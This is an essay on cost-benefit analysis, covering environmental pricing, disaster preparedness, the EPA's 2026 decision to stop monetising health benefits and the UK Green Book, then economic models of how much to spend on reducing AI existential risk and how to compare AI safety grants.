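The philosopher Mark Sagoff once asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had visited the valley or expected to visit it as it was, and many more said they would go to the resort. But nearly all thought it would be wrong to build it. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), Sagoff explains that they answered the questions about visiting as consumers, and the question about building as citizens judging what the country should do. He thinks asking how much they would pay to stop the resort is the same mistake as asking jurors how much they would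 pay for a conviction.

Sen objects to the question for a different reason. The amount he would give to prevent environmental damage may well depend on whether others contribute, unlike the amount he would pay for toothpaste. A resident might offer £12 towards sirens if everyone else paid £12 too, but nothing if no one else contributed.

The voting questions that the NOAA panel recommended largely meet Sen's objection. They meet Sagoff's only in part, because respondents still have to weigh their principles against what they would personally pay. Another reply to Sagoff is that citizens need to know what a policy costs and how many people it would protect before they can judge it well. Cost-benefit analysis can supply some of that information and leave the decision to them.

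Adding people's concern for others to the total also requires care. Suppose two neighbours each value their own protection at £8, the sirens cost £10 each, and each neighbour cares half as much about the other's wellbeing as about their own. An analyst might add £4 for this concern, get £12, and approve the sirens. But a neighbour who cares about the other's wellbeing also cares about the other's £10 bill:

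(8 − 10) + ½ × (8 − 10) = −3.

Both are £3 worse off, so the analyst should have left out their concern for each other. She should include it if they care about each other's safety but not each other's finances.

### Benefits that are hard to count

Ackerman and Heinzerling also object that officials tend to treat a benefit without a price as if it were worth nothing. Suppose restoring a marsh upstream costs £10m, prevents £8m of flood damage and gives the region birds and scenery that nobody has priced. The headline benefit-cost ratio is 0.8, which excludes the value of the birds and scenery.

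Defenders of pricing also worry that people ignore whatever has no price, but they conclude that refusing to price safety will not protect it. HM Treasury argues that leaving out a value for reductions in fatal risk would in effect treat human safety as worthless.

A break-even figure helps when most of the benefits have prices. The marsh is worth restoring if its birds and scenery are worth at least £2m, or £2 per resident, and a minister can form a reasonable opinion about that. If the marsh cost £100m, the birds and scenery would have to be worth £92 per resident, and the minister would learn very little from the priced benefits.

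Leaded petrol is evidence for both sides. Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey argued in 2004 that a cost-benefit analysis in the early 1970s would probably not have supported removing the lead, because scientists could not yet measure much of the harm. In 1985, under President Reagan, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) priced the benefits of cutting lead and found that they far exceeded the costs, and the agency lowered the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.1. Waiting for these estimates would have delayed the first controls, but once available, they justified much stricter ones.

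### The case for explicit numbers

Sunstein's main argument for cost-benefit analysis, in *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018) and earlier work, is that people misjudge risks when they rely on whatever comes to mind. Readers may demand more rescue boats after a newspaper prints a picture of a family drowned in a flood, but newspapers don't print pictures of people who left their cellars in time. Including averted deaths in a calculation makes officials consider people whom neither they nor the voters can see.

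Some critics think cost-benefit analysis is biased against regulation. In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), the legal scholars Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore accept that analysts have often made biased choices. Some counted a rule's harmful side effects but ignored its beneficial ones, or assumed that companies would never find cheaper ways to comply. Revesz and Livermore think analysts can correct these mistakes, and that environmental groups who refused to take part left the method to their opponents.

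### How American voters reward relief and preparedness

If voters overlook the people prevention saves, politicians should gain fewer votes from preparing for a disaster than from paying for relief afterwards. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this using results from presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in about 3,100 American counties.

They added up what the federal government spent on disaster relief and preparedness in each county in the three years before each election. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris. Preparedness included flood control and planning for earthquakes. They then compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, disaster damage and the governing party's previous share of the vote.

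Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the governing party's share of the vote by about 0.77 percentage points. Healy and Malhotra calculate that an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. The same increase in preparedness spending was associated with a fall of about 0.2 points (95% interval −0.6 to +0.1). The true effect could therefore be slightly positive, but it is very unlikely to be as large as that of relief.

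Politicians spent the money much as these results would suggest. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05bn a year on relief and $195m on preparedness. Relief grew quickly, while preparedness did not keep up:

| Election | Relief per person, previous three years | Preparedness per person, previous three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 |
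| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 |

The preparedness figures leave out grants to fire departments, which grew after the attacks of September 2001 and were mostly related to terrorism. With those grants included, the figure for 2004 is $3.55.

Healy and Malhotra also estimate that each $1 of preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage over the next four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and wear. The standard error implies a wide range for the total, roughly $3 to $28. They also added $1 per person to their spending measure, but the calculation treats a 1% rise in actual spending as a 1% rise in this larger figure. In a county that spent $1 per person, this doubles the apparent effect. They acknowledge that the next project would probably return less than the average one, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Even so, preparedness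 would be worth its cost if each $1 prevented only a small fraction of $15 in damage.

Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as debris removal. So they neglect other shared benefits as well as prevention. Several other explanations fit the data less well, because voters ignored preparedness projects even when the same president started and finished them, and ignored large projects as well as small ones. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether voters would reward preparedness paid to individuals, because only 0.4% of the spending took that form.

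Attention seems to matter too, at least for a while. In late 2006, about a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern, although the change in the question explains some of the fall. A federal programme called Project Impact gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1m and involved local leaders and businesses. The governing party's share of the vote rose by 1.9 points more in those counties than elsewhere, but the communities may have differed in other ways.

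Later research is more favourable to voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises work by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor (2022), says that legislators typically underestimate how much the public cares about preparedness. Voters who care about preparedness could still fail to reward it if they don't know who paid for it.

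Evidence from American elections therefore gives good support to Sunstein's claim that people overlook unseen beneficiaries. There is less support for his proposed remedy of publishing estimates of avoided damage, because Healy and Malhotra did not test whether doing so changes votes or budgets. Such estimates may still help officials who have some freedom from electoral pressure. But a politician seeking re-election could read that preparedness returns $15 for every $1 and still prefer to spend on relief.

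### The EPA stops pricing the health benefits of cleaner air

For decades, the EPA had put money values on the deaths and illnesses that its air pollution rules would prevent. According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), it announced on 12 January 2026 that it would stop doing this for ozone and fine particles, which damage the heart and lungs. It made the announcement in the economic analysis of a new rule for fossil fuel turbines. The agency would still estimate changes in emissions, and it still put companies' costs in dollars.

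The EPA said it would not resume the practice until it was confident enough in its modelling. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, by economists at a Washington research institute, answers its reasons in turn:

| The EPA's reason | The economists' reply |
|---|---|
| Single estimates gave the public a false sense of precision | The agency has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades |
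| The money values are too uncertain | A review found 277 studies of the value of a statistical life, covering 49 countries |
| Benefits are doubtful where air already meets the legal standard | The standard is a policy choice, and the evidence suggests that cleaner air still saves lives below it |
| Most benefits of many rules came from pollutants the rules did not target | Analysts should count every effect of a rule, intended or not |

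The EPA is right that estimates become less certain where the air is already fairly clean, and Resources for the Future accepts this, but the uncertainty is a reason to report a wider range. When the agency tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and return as much as $77 for every $1 spent. Even if $77 were ten times too high, the standard would still return $7.70 for every $1 spent.

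The agency also applied its argument only to the benefits. Estimates of what companies will spend are uncertain too, partly because nobody knows what cheaper methods engineers will find. The turbine analysis discussed this uncertainty in six lines, without figures. The economists had shown the danger of counting only one side when they studied rules that the first Trump administration considered repealing. Repealing some of these rules, such as a 2016 rule on emissions from oil and gas production, looked worthwhile if they counted only the industry's savings, but the lost benefits would have been larger than those savings.

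After heavy criticism, the EPA's press secretary said the agency was still considering health effects and would stop putting dollar amounts on them only while it reviewed its methods, according to an NPR story on the Boston broadcaster GBH's website. In the same story, Revesz said benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when the costs have one. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under President George W. Bush, said the EPA must consider both costs and benefits but no enforceable rule specifies how.

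*Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (February 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the decision did not change the legal basis for the turbine limits. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set them based on the best available technology and its cost, without weighing that cost against the value of better health. For the national air quality standards, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider cost at all. The law firm also reports that the EPA plans to seek peer review of any new method for describing the uncertainty.

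The turbine rule is expected to cut nitrogen oxides by only 15 to 296 tons in 2032, so the decision matters mainly as a precedent for larger rules. The decision supports Revesz's view that leaving a benefit unpriced makes it easier to neglect. But it also gives Ackerman and Heinzerling a good argument for laws that require protection directly, because an administration can stop calculating a number much more easily than it can persuade Congress to rewrite the Clean Air Act.

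### Britain keeps the ratios but drops the thresholds

The British government also decided that officials trusted money values too much, but it kept the calculations. During its 2025 review, HM Treasury heard that some proposals could get funding only if their benefit-cost ratio was above a fixed level, such as 1 or 2. This made the ratio a target, so officials spent their time finding more benefits to price, and projects whose main benefits had no price were at a disadvantage.

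The 2026 edition of the Green Book rejects such thresholds. It also recommends a summary table that puts unpriced effects, risks and the distribution of gains beside the priced costs and benefits. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger*, by a former Treasury official, supports the smaller role for the ratio but also supports continued rigorous scrutiny of proposals with low ratios.

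Many people from outside London had complained that the ratios favoured the capital, where land is expensive and more people live close to each new project. The review found no conclusive evidence of this bias, but HM Treasury admitted that it could not easily disprove it, because the government had published so few of its business cases.

New guidance may not be enough to change how officials behave. A review in 2020 found that decisions relied heavily on benefit-cost ratios, and later editions of the Green Book said that a ratio alone could not establish value for money, but people were making the same complaint in 2025. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) says the new approach will shape decisions such as Northern Powerhouse Rail, a set of proposed rail improvements in the north of England. But in June 2026 the Treasury had not yet issued its promised guidance on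 how much detail a business case needs, or its further guidance on projects meant to transform an area.

Dropping the thresholds answers the complaint that officials treat unpriced benefits as zero, but it creates a risk that ministers will exaggerate those benefits. A minister who likes a project with a ratio of 0.5 can now say that its unpriced benefits make up the difference. If the project is a flood barrier that costs £100m, those benefits would have to be worth £50m. The government has begun to publish the business cases for major projects, so outsiders can check whether officials calculated that figure and gave a good reason to believe the benefits are worth that much.

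## How much to spend on reducing AI risk

The worst harm that AI safety researchers try to prevent is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A few economists and philosophers have used the value of a statistical life to estimate how much to spend on this work, and their estimates range from about $1bn to several trillion dollars a year.

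### Jones's choice between consumption and survival

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10m, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

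Jones then builds a model that counts only the interests of people alive today. A typical person has income y. She spends x on lowering the risk of extinction and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is her wellbeing from consumption now, V is her wellbeing over the rest of her life if she survives, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs her as much wellbeing now as it adds through a better chance of survival:

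u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns this into a product of three factors. If s is the share of income she spends on safety, then

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so $10m is about 180 years of consumption. For a rough answer, Jones takes a risk of 1% and an elasticity of 0.01:

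0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The elasticity of 0.01 is a guess, though it seems cautious, since doubling the spending would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. If the elasticity were ten times higher and the risk ten times lower, the product would still be 1.8%.

### The baseline optimum

The rough calculation treats effectiveness as fixed, although it should change with spending. In the full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which leaves 0.5^1.58, or about a third, of the removable risk. The total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

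The three factors explain why this is so much higher than 1.8%. The value of life in the last column is recalculated from his assumptions.

| Factor | Rough sum | Baseline optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness (elasticity) | 0.01 | 0.275 |
| Remaining risk | 1% | 0.67% |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | about 103 |
| Product | 1.8% | about 19% |
| Share of GDP | 1.8% | 15.8% |

The remaining risk and the value of life are both lower at the optimum than in the rough sum, so the whole increase comes from effectiveness, which is 27 times higher.

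Changing one assumption at a time gives spending levels from 5.9% of GDP (if money can remove only a fifth of the risk) to 29.5% (if people also care about one future generation as large as their own).

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%, and between the two in fewer than 2%. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he considers.

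### When the best amount is zero

Spending nothing is optimal when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones derives an approximate condition for this:

share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates × years of spending × willingness to pay < 1.

Willingness to pay here means the value of eliminating all the removable risk, as a fraction of one year's GDP. A life is taken to be worth about 120 years of consumption, after discounting and allowing for the ten years that will have passed. The removable risk is 0.5%, so eliminating it is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold of 1 at which spending becomes worthwhile. If safety spending were five times less effective, the baseline's 3 would fall to 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the best budget would fall from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

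A fivefold error in effectiveness is easy to imagine, because nobody has measured it.

### Ten years of benefits and one year of costs

The baseline result also appears to contain a mistake about time. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP. By Jones's own figures, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP. This programme eliminates two-thirds of that risk, so it is worth about 40% of a year's GDP and costs about four times that.

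The likely cause is that the equation counts the benefit of ten years of safety spending but subtracts the cost of only one. In his introduction, Jones avoids this by spreading the value of a 1% risk reduction over 10 to 20 years, which gives 5–10% of income a year. The table shows the results when the equation includes the cost of all ten years. The figures are recalculations, except for Jones's own results for risks of 1% and 2%.

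| Risk without any spending | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share with ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The correction makes spending look ten times less worthwhile, so Jones's answer for a 1% risk actually applies to a 10% risk. The simulations use the same equation, so their average of 8.1% is also too high. Gilson (2026) still reported that average in a January article for Stanford's business school.

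Very large budgets can still be justified after this correction if the risk is high enough. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, although those estimates were not specifically about the next ten years. But his most striking claim, that a selfish person who puts the risk at only 1% should want to spend a large part of GDP, no longer holds. If people also care about one future generation, the corrected optimum for a 1% risk is about 5% of GDP.

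The rough sum needs the same adjustment. Its 1.8% of a year's consumption becomes 0.18% a year when people spread it over ten years.

### What asteroid defence implies about the value of life

In *Existential AI risk*, her discussion of Jones, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more but doubts that $10m per life reflects what governments will pay to prevent extinction. She compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill everyone.

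She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3bn on learning to deflect asteroids. She guesses that this halved the risk of an impact that would devastate the country, which lowers each American's chance of dying over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that averts about 4,100 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75m each. Jones's comparable figure is $7.5m.

Her calculation shows what governments have done, which may be too little. In a 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge whether governments spend enough on such unlikely events. The limits on scaling up the value of a statistical life, described earlier, are a separate reason for caution when a risk is as large as 1%.

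Defending against asteroids and preventing extinction by AI are also global public goods, so, as she points out, each government has a reason to leave the cost to others. If rich countries slow their own AI development, other countries may even speed theirs up.

### Pricing a list of measures

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to assess whether a particular list of measures is worth its cost to Americans, rather than to find the best total to spend. They don't appeal to the enormous number of future lives that extinction would prevent, as many people who worry about extinction do, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject.

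Their list covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They expect it to cost less than $400bn over ten years, and the items they price add up to about $320bn. Most of that is for biological threats, including $122bn for a network that would look for new pathogens in water. AI safety and governance together account for up to $10bn.

They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the measures would lower the chance of one in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has three steps:

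1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
2. At $7m per life, the lowest official US figure they found, the lives are worth $1.27tn.
3. If all the benefits arrive after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646bn.

The list therefore passes, with a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1.6. About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans already alive, so the list would pass even if we counted only their benefits.

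Most of these assumptions are deliberately unfavourable to the measures. The exception is the reduction of 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is more realistic. The 0.1 figure is still an assertion, and the list of measures would fail the cost-benefit test if the true reduction were below 0.06 points.

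A good result for the whole list also does not show that the AI measures are worthwhile. On the same assumptions, $10bn of AI work passes a cost-benefit test by itself if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a much easier claim to accept than anything Jones needs, because the budget is much smaller, at $1bn a year compared with more than $310bn for 1% of US GDP.

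In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare human wellbeing across scenarios that range from extinction to extreme abundance. They also conclude that even a small chance of extinction justifies large investments in safety. But they include the option of not developing the most powerful AI at all, which Jones leaves out of this model, and find that people would prefer it in some cases. Where that option is available, the most people should pay for safety research depends partly on how much they would lose by waiting.

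### How much risk safety research removes

The weakest input in all this work is the estimate of how much risk a given amount of safety research removes. Forecasters and surveys provide estimates of the risk itself, and economists have studied the value of life for decades. But Jones offers only judgements about how effective the research is, as do Shulman and Thornley.

Whether extra spending is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it reduces the risk, as Jones's two calculations show. Suppose the United States raised its spending from $1bn to $56bn a year for ten years, at an extra cost of $550bn. With the constant elasticity of 0.01 from his rough calculation, a 1% risk would fall by about 0.04 percentage points. At $10m per American life, that is worth $1.3tn, well above the cost. With the assumptions of his full model, the risk would fall by only 0.006 percentage points, which is worth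 $0.2tn, less than the cost.

The two differ mainly in how productive the early spending is. In the full model, Jones infers the effect of the first billion dollars from a guess about what a whole year's GDP would achieve. Researchers would probably do the most promising work first, so the first billion may be far more productive than this inference suggests. An optimum of zero in the corrected model is therefore weak evidence against spending a few billion dollars.

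The economist Li Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) centres on effectiveness, which he says nobody has measured in terms of risk. He infers a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. The group judged that outside safety assessors and a government cap on risk could cut this chance to about 40%.

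Gan treats the improvement as if it came from a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual pace. He measures danger by cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H):

- A 75% chance of catastrophe is a hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance is a hazard of 0.511.
- The existing AI systems add 0.018 during the pause, so the later development can add only 0.493.
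- Twelve months of research must therefore reduce the later hazard to 0.493 ÷ 1.386, or 35.6% of what it was.
- That requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of the hazard that remains.

The 8.3% comes from one group's judgement and Gan's decision to represent their policy as a pause, not from data about safety research. If the group had said 60% instead of 40%, the same method would give about 3.6% a month.

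Gan acknowledges this. Suppose a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling, roughly 1.6% for each of three companies, and to delay AI progress by no more than a year. In his scenario, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy if safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes. A regulator therefore cannot honestly make both promises without evidence of how productive the research is.

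### Who should give up computing power

Safety research requires computing power as well as money, and AI companies could use that computing power for other things. In a second paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks who should give it up. He imagines a company that uses 50% of its computing power to develop stronger AI, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers.

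If the company takes computing power from customers, they get less service now, but new AI systems arrive on time. Taking it from development delays those systems. This gives safety researchers more time before each advance, but also prolongs the danger from existing systems and makes customers wait longer for better ones.

Whether it is better to take computing power from customers or from development depends on what happens when development is complete. If customers can then use all the computing power that development no longer needs, they benefit from development finishing early. In that case, taking power from customers removes more risk per unit of service lost (0.084 in Gan's units) than taking it from development (0.062). If customers can use none of it, they lose less from a delay, and taking power from development is better, removing 0.111 per unit. The two sources are equally good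 if customers end up with 63.5% of the total.

Real companies may differ from Gan's example. He cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to purposes other than serving paying customers. With so much available for development, a small cut causes little delay. On those figures, the company should take computing power from development even if customers could later use everything that development frees.

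This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is 75% or 25%, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on who should pay. It is more sensitive to errors about safety research. Gan assumes that half of the usual progress in safety needs no dedicated computing power, because researchers learn from systems already in use. If the true share is higher, slowing development becomes more attractive.

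### Are the probabilities good enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so they have to rely on personal judgement, which is hard to check for the reasons described earlier.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari raises similar doubts about the survey Jones cites. He suggests the answers may reflect overconfidence or the wording of the questions. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many questions took the perspective of people already worried about extinction.

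Jones replies in Gilson's article that nobody has to believe the probability is 90% before acting, because even 1% would justify large sums. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that their conclusion often requires only that the risk exceed a low threshold. This reply is good when the budget is small. If each life is valued at $10m, spending $1bn a year for ten years is worthwhile for Americans if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 340,000. Spending 1% of GDP a year over the same period requires a reduction of about 1 in 1,100. If the total risk is 1%, the smaller programme has to remove only about one part in 3,400 of it, while the larger one has to remove about a tenth.

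Another response, suggested by Lashkari, is to plan for the worst plausible probability. That favours more spending if only the size of the risk is uncertain. But the worst plausible assumption about safety research is that it achieves nothing, and someone who plans for that should spend nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strong against any precise optimum, including Jones's, but much weaker against a budget of a few billion dollars.

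### Can the field use the money well?

Even if a large budget would be worthwhile in principle, there may be too few good projects to fund. If each researcher cost $500,000 a year, including equipment, $310bn would pay for 620,000 of them. Most would have to come from other fields, and experienced supervisors would be scarce. Lashkari puts all AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so a safety budget of 1% of GDP would have roughly matched it.

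Safety researchers could use more computing power without first hiring anyone. But Gan assumes that returns fall quickly, so in his model multiplying safety's share of computing power by 20 makes research only 2.7 times as fast. The 2.7 figure is also an assumption, though falling returns are plausible when the same few teams receive more machines.

A shortage of good projects limits how fast spending should grow more than how large it should eventually become. Governments could pay to train researchers now and raise research budgets as they qualify. This plan would work less well if the danger is only a few years away, which is also when spending is most urgent.

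How much to spend on reducing AI risk may soon become a practical question. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forum post by PierreChuzeville (2026), cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new philanthropic wealth could support $37bn to $100bn of giving a year across all causes. Even if only a few per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be a large sum for the field.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

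Some safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, a method that helps engineers understand why a system makes mistakes can also help them build a stronger one. Suppose a programme lowers the risk by 0.10 points directly but raises it by 0.04 points because more dangerous systems arrive sooner, for a net reduction of 0.06 points. If the increase were larger than the direct reduction, spending more on the programme would raise the risk.

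In Jones's model, more spending always lowers the risk, so the model excludes the possibility that safety work raises the risk by speeding up AI development. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be cleanly separated from the pace of development, because most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. Gan allows for safety work that speeds up development when he studies regulators who must set rules before they know how safety research works. In his tests, fixing the rules early does little harm unless safety work has this effect.

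One remedy is to fund work that is unlikely to make AI stronger, such as independent testing. Another is to take the computing power from development rather than from customers, because the resulting slowdown offsets at least some of the unintended help. The objection is therefore more about what to fund and where the resources come from than about whether to spend anything.

### What people spend now

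Nobody publishes a complete total for AI safety spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism put it at about $9m in 2017, and it is far larger now. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60m in 2025. The total on its website rose from $89m at the end of that year to $266m by June 2026, or about $350m a year at that pace. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100m in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20m to $40m.

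These three add up to about $0.5bn, although some of the money may go to other causes or appear in more than one funder's figures. The total excludes other philanthropic funders, governments and the AI companies' own research. Company spending is especially hard to estimate. Gan cites figures from Anthropic in which safety took about 6% of the computing power used for research in one week of 2026.

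| | Share of US GDP | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 15.8% | $4.9tn |
| Average of Jones's simulations | 8.1% | $2.5tn |
| Jones's minimum for most cases | 1% | $310bn |
| Jones's rough sum, spread over ten years | 0.18% | $56bn |
| Shulman and Thornley's AI measures | 0.003% | $1bn |
| The three funders in 2026 | 0.002% | $0.5bn |

Even if governments and companies bring the true annual total to $3bn, that is only a hundredth of Jones's 1% of GDP. For comparison, Lashkari puts American spending on limiting climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP. But $3bn would be three times what Shulman and Thornley budgeted for AI each year. Their $10bn total was for measures the US government could fund, so private grants are not an exact substitute. Still, their analysis gives little support for a budget hundreds of times larger.

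Given the incentives, one would expect low spending. Jones describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would prefer everyone to slow down but gains by racing whatever the others do. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use and spending the revenue on safety research. Chevalier notes that in 2025 the US government was instead cutting spending on AI risk in its 2026 budgets, while keeping spending on asteroid defence steady.

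## Comparing AI safety grants and programmes before funding them

Funders have to choose among applicants long before anyone could know whether the work prevented a catastrophe, so they usually compare earlier results. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published the fullest attempt at this so far, a set of models that rank programmes by how much useful research they lead people to do.

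### Counting research years

The models use a unit called the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability and peak productivity. The topic must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Over a participant's career, the total is

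QARYs = s × a × ∫₀⁶⁰ h(t) v(t) p(t) k(t) d(t) dt.

Here, s is a weight for the type of job and a is ability. The integral adds up research time (h) over sixty years, multiplied by the relevance of the topic (v), productivity compared with its peak (p), the chance of still working in AI (k) and a discount for later work (d). Analysts calculate the total with and without the programme, and credit the programme with the difference.

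In the simplest example, ten undergraduates take a course that costs $200,000. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and a career would last 58 years. The course moves them to adversarial robustness from a topic with no relevance to safety. With no other adjustments, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the course produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1m.

The full models replace these round numbers with estimates. For students, these include the chances that they will pursue safety research seriously, enter a leading PhD programme and find a research post. A professor counts as ten scientists, while an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a scientist. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in an AI system, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

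| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One year's funding for a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
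| Workshop at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Readers asked how a scientist could produce 84 research years in one year. The model assumes this scientist has ten times the average ability and works on trojans, which gives 100 QARYs before small deductions for time and productivity.

### Why the social scores 6,000 times higher than the fellowship

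The numbers of people below are inferred from the models' intermediate results.

| | Atlas Fellowship | NeurIPS social |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 110 | about 300 |
| Cost per person | about $80,000 | about $17 |
| QARYs per person, weighted for career | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Also weighted for ability and relevance | 28 | 7 |
| Also adjusted for productivity, leaving AI and time | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The fellowship costs about 4,600 times as much per person as the social, and each person at the social produces about 1.3 times as many QARYs as a fellow. Multiplying these ratios gives the roughly 6,000-fold gap in cost-effectiveness.

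Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from cost, which is the easiest input to check. But the ranking also depends on the assumption that a party guest does slightly more for safety research than a student who spends ten days on a selective programme. CAIS's rough count of guests included anyone who stayed more than five minutes. One reader who ran the code was surprised by the estimate that each guest gained half a research year, and wondered whether CAIS knew of a valuable collaboration that had begun at the party.

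The social does well partly because many of its guests are professors, and partly because the models discount research by 20% for each year of delay. Work done eight years from now counts for 0.8⁸, or 17%, of work done today, which lowers the value of high school students' research because they start late. Before the adjustments in the last row, a fellow was worth four times as much as a guest, and the gap in cost-effectiveness was about 1,200 instead of 6,000.

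If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, that is equivalent to a discount rate of 25% in the formula for public projects, far above the UK Treasury's 3%. CAIS argues that new research fields often grow exponentially, so people who join early have an outsized influence. Others expect the most useful safety work to need more advanced AI systems than exist today. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value with each year of delay would accept 0.23 years of research eight years from now in place of one year today, whereas CAIS would want six years. According to the abstract of an earlier modelling project, on the Future of Life Institute's website, direct safety work is the better choice if human-level AI will arrive soon, and theory and capacity building are better if it is far off.

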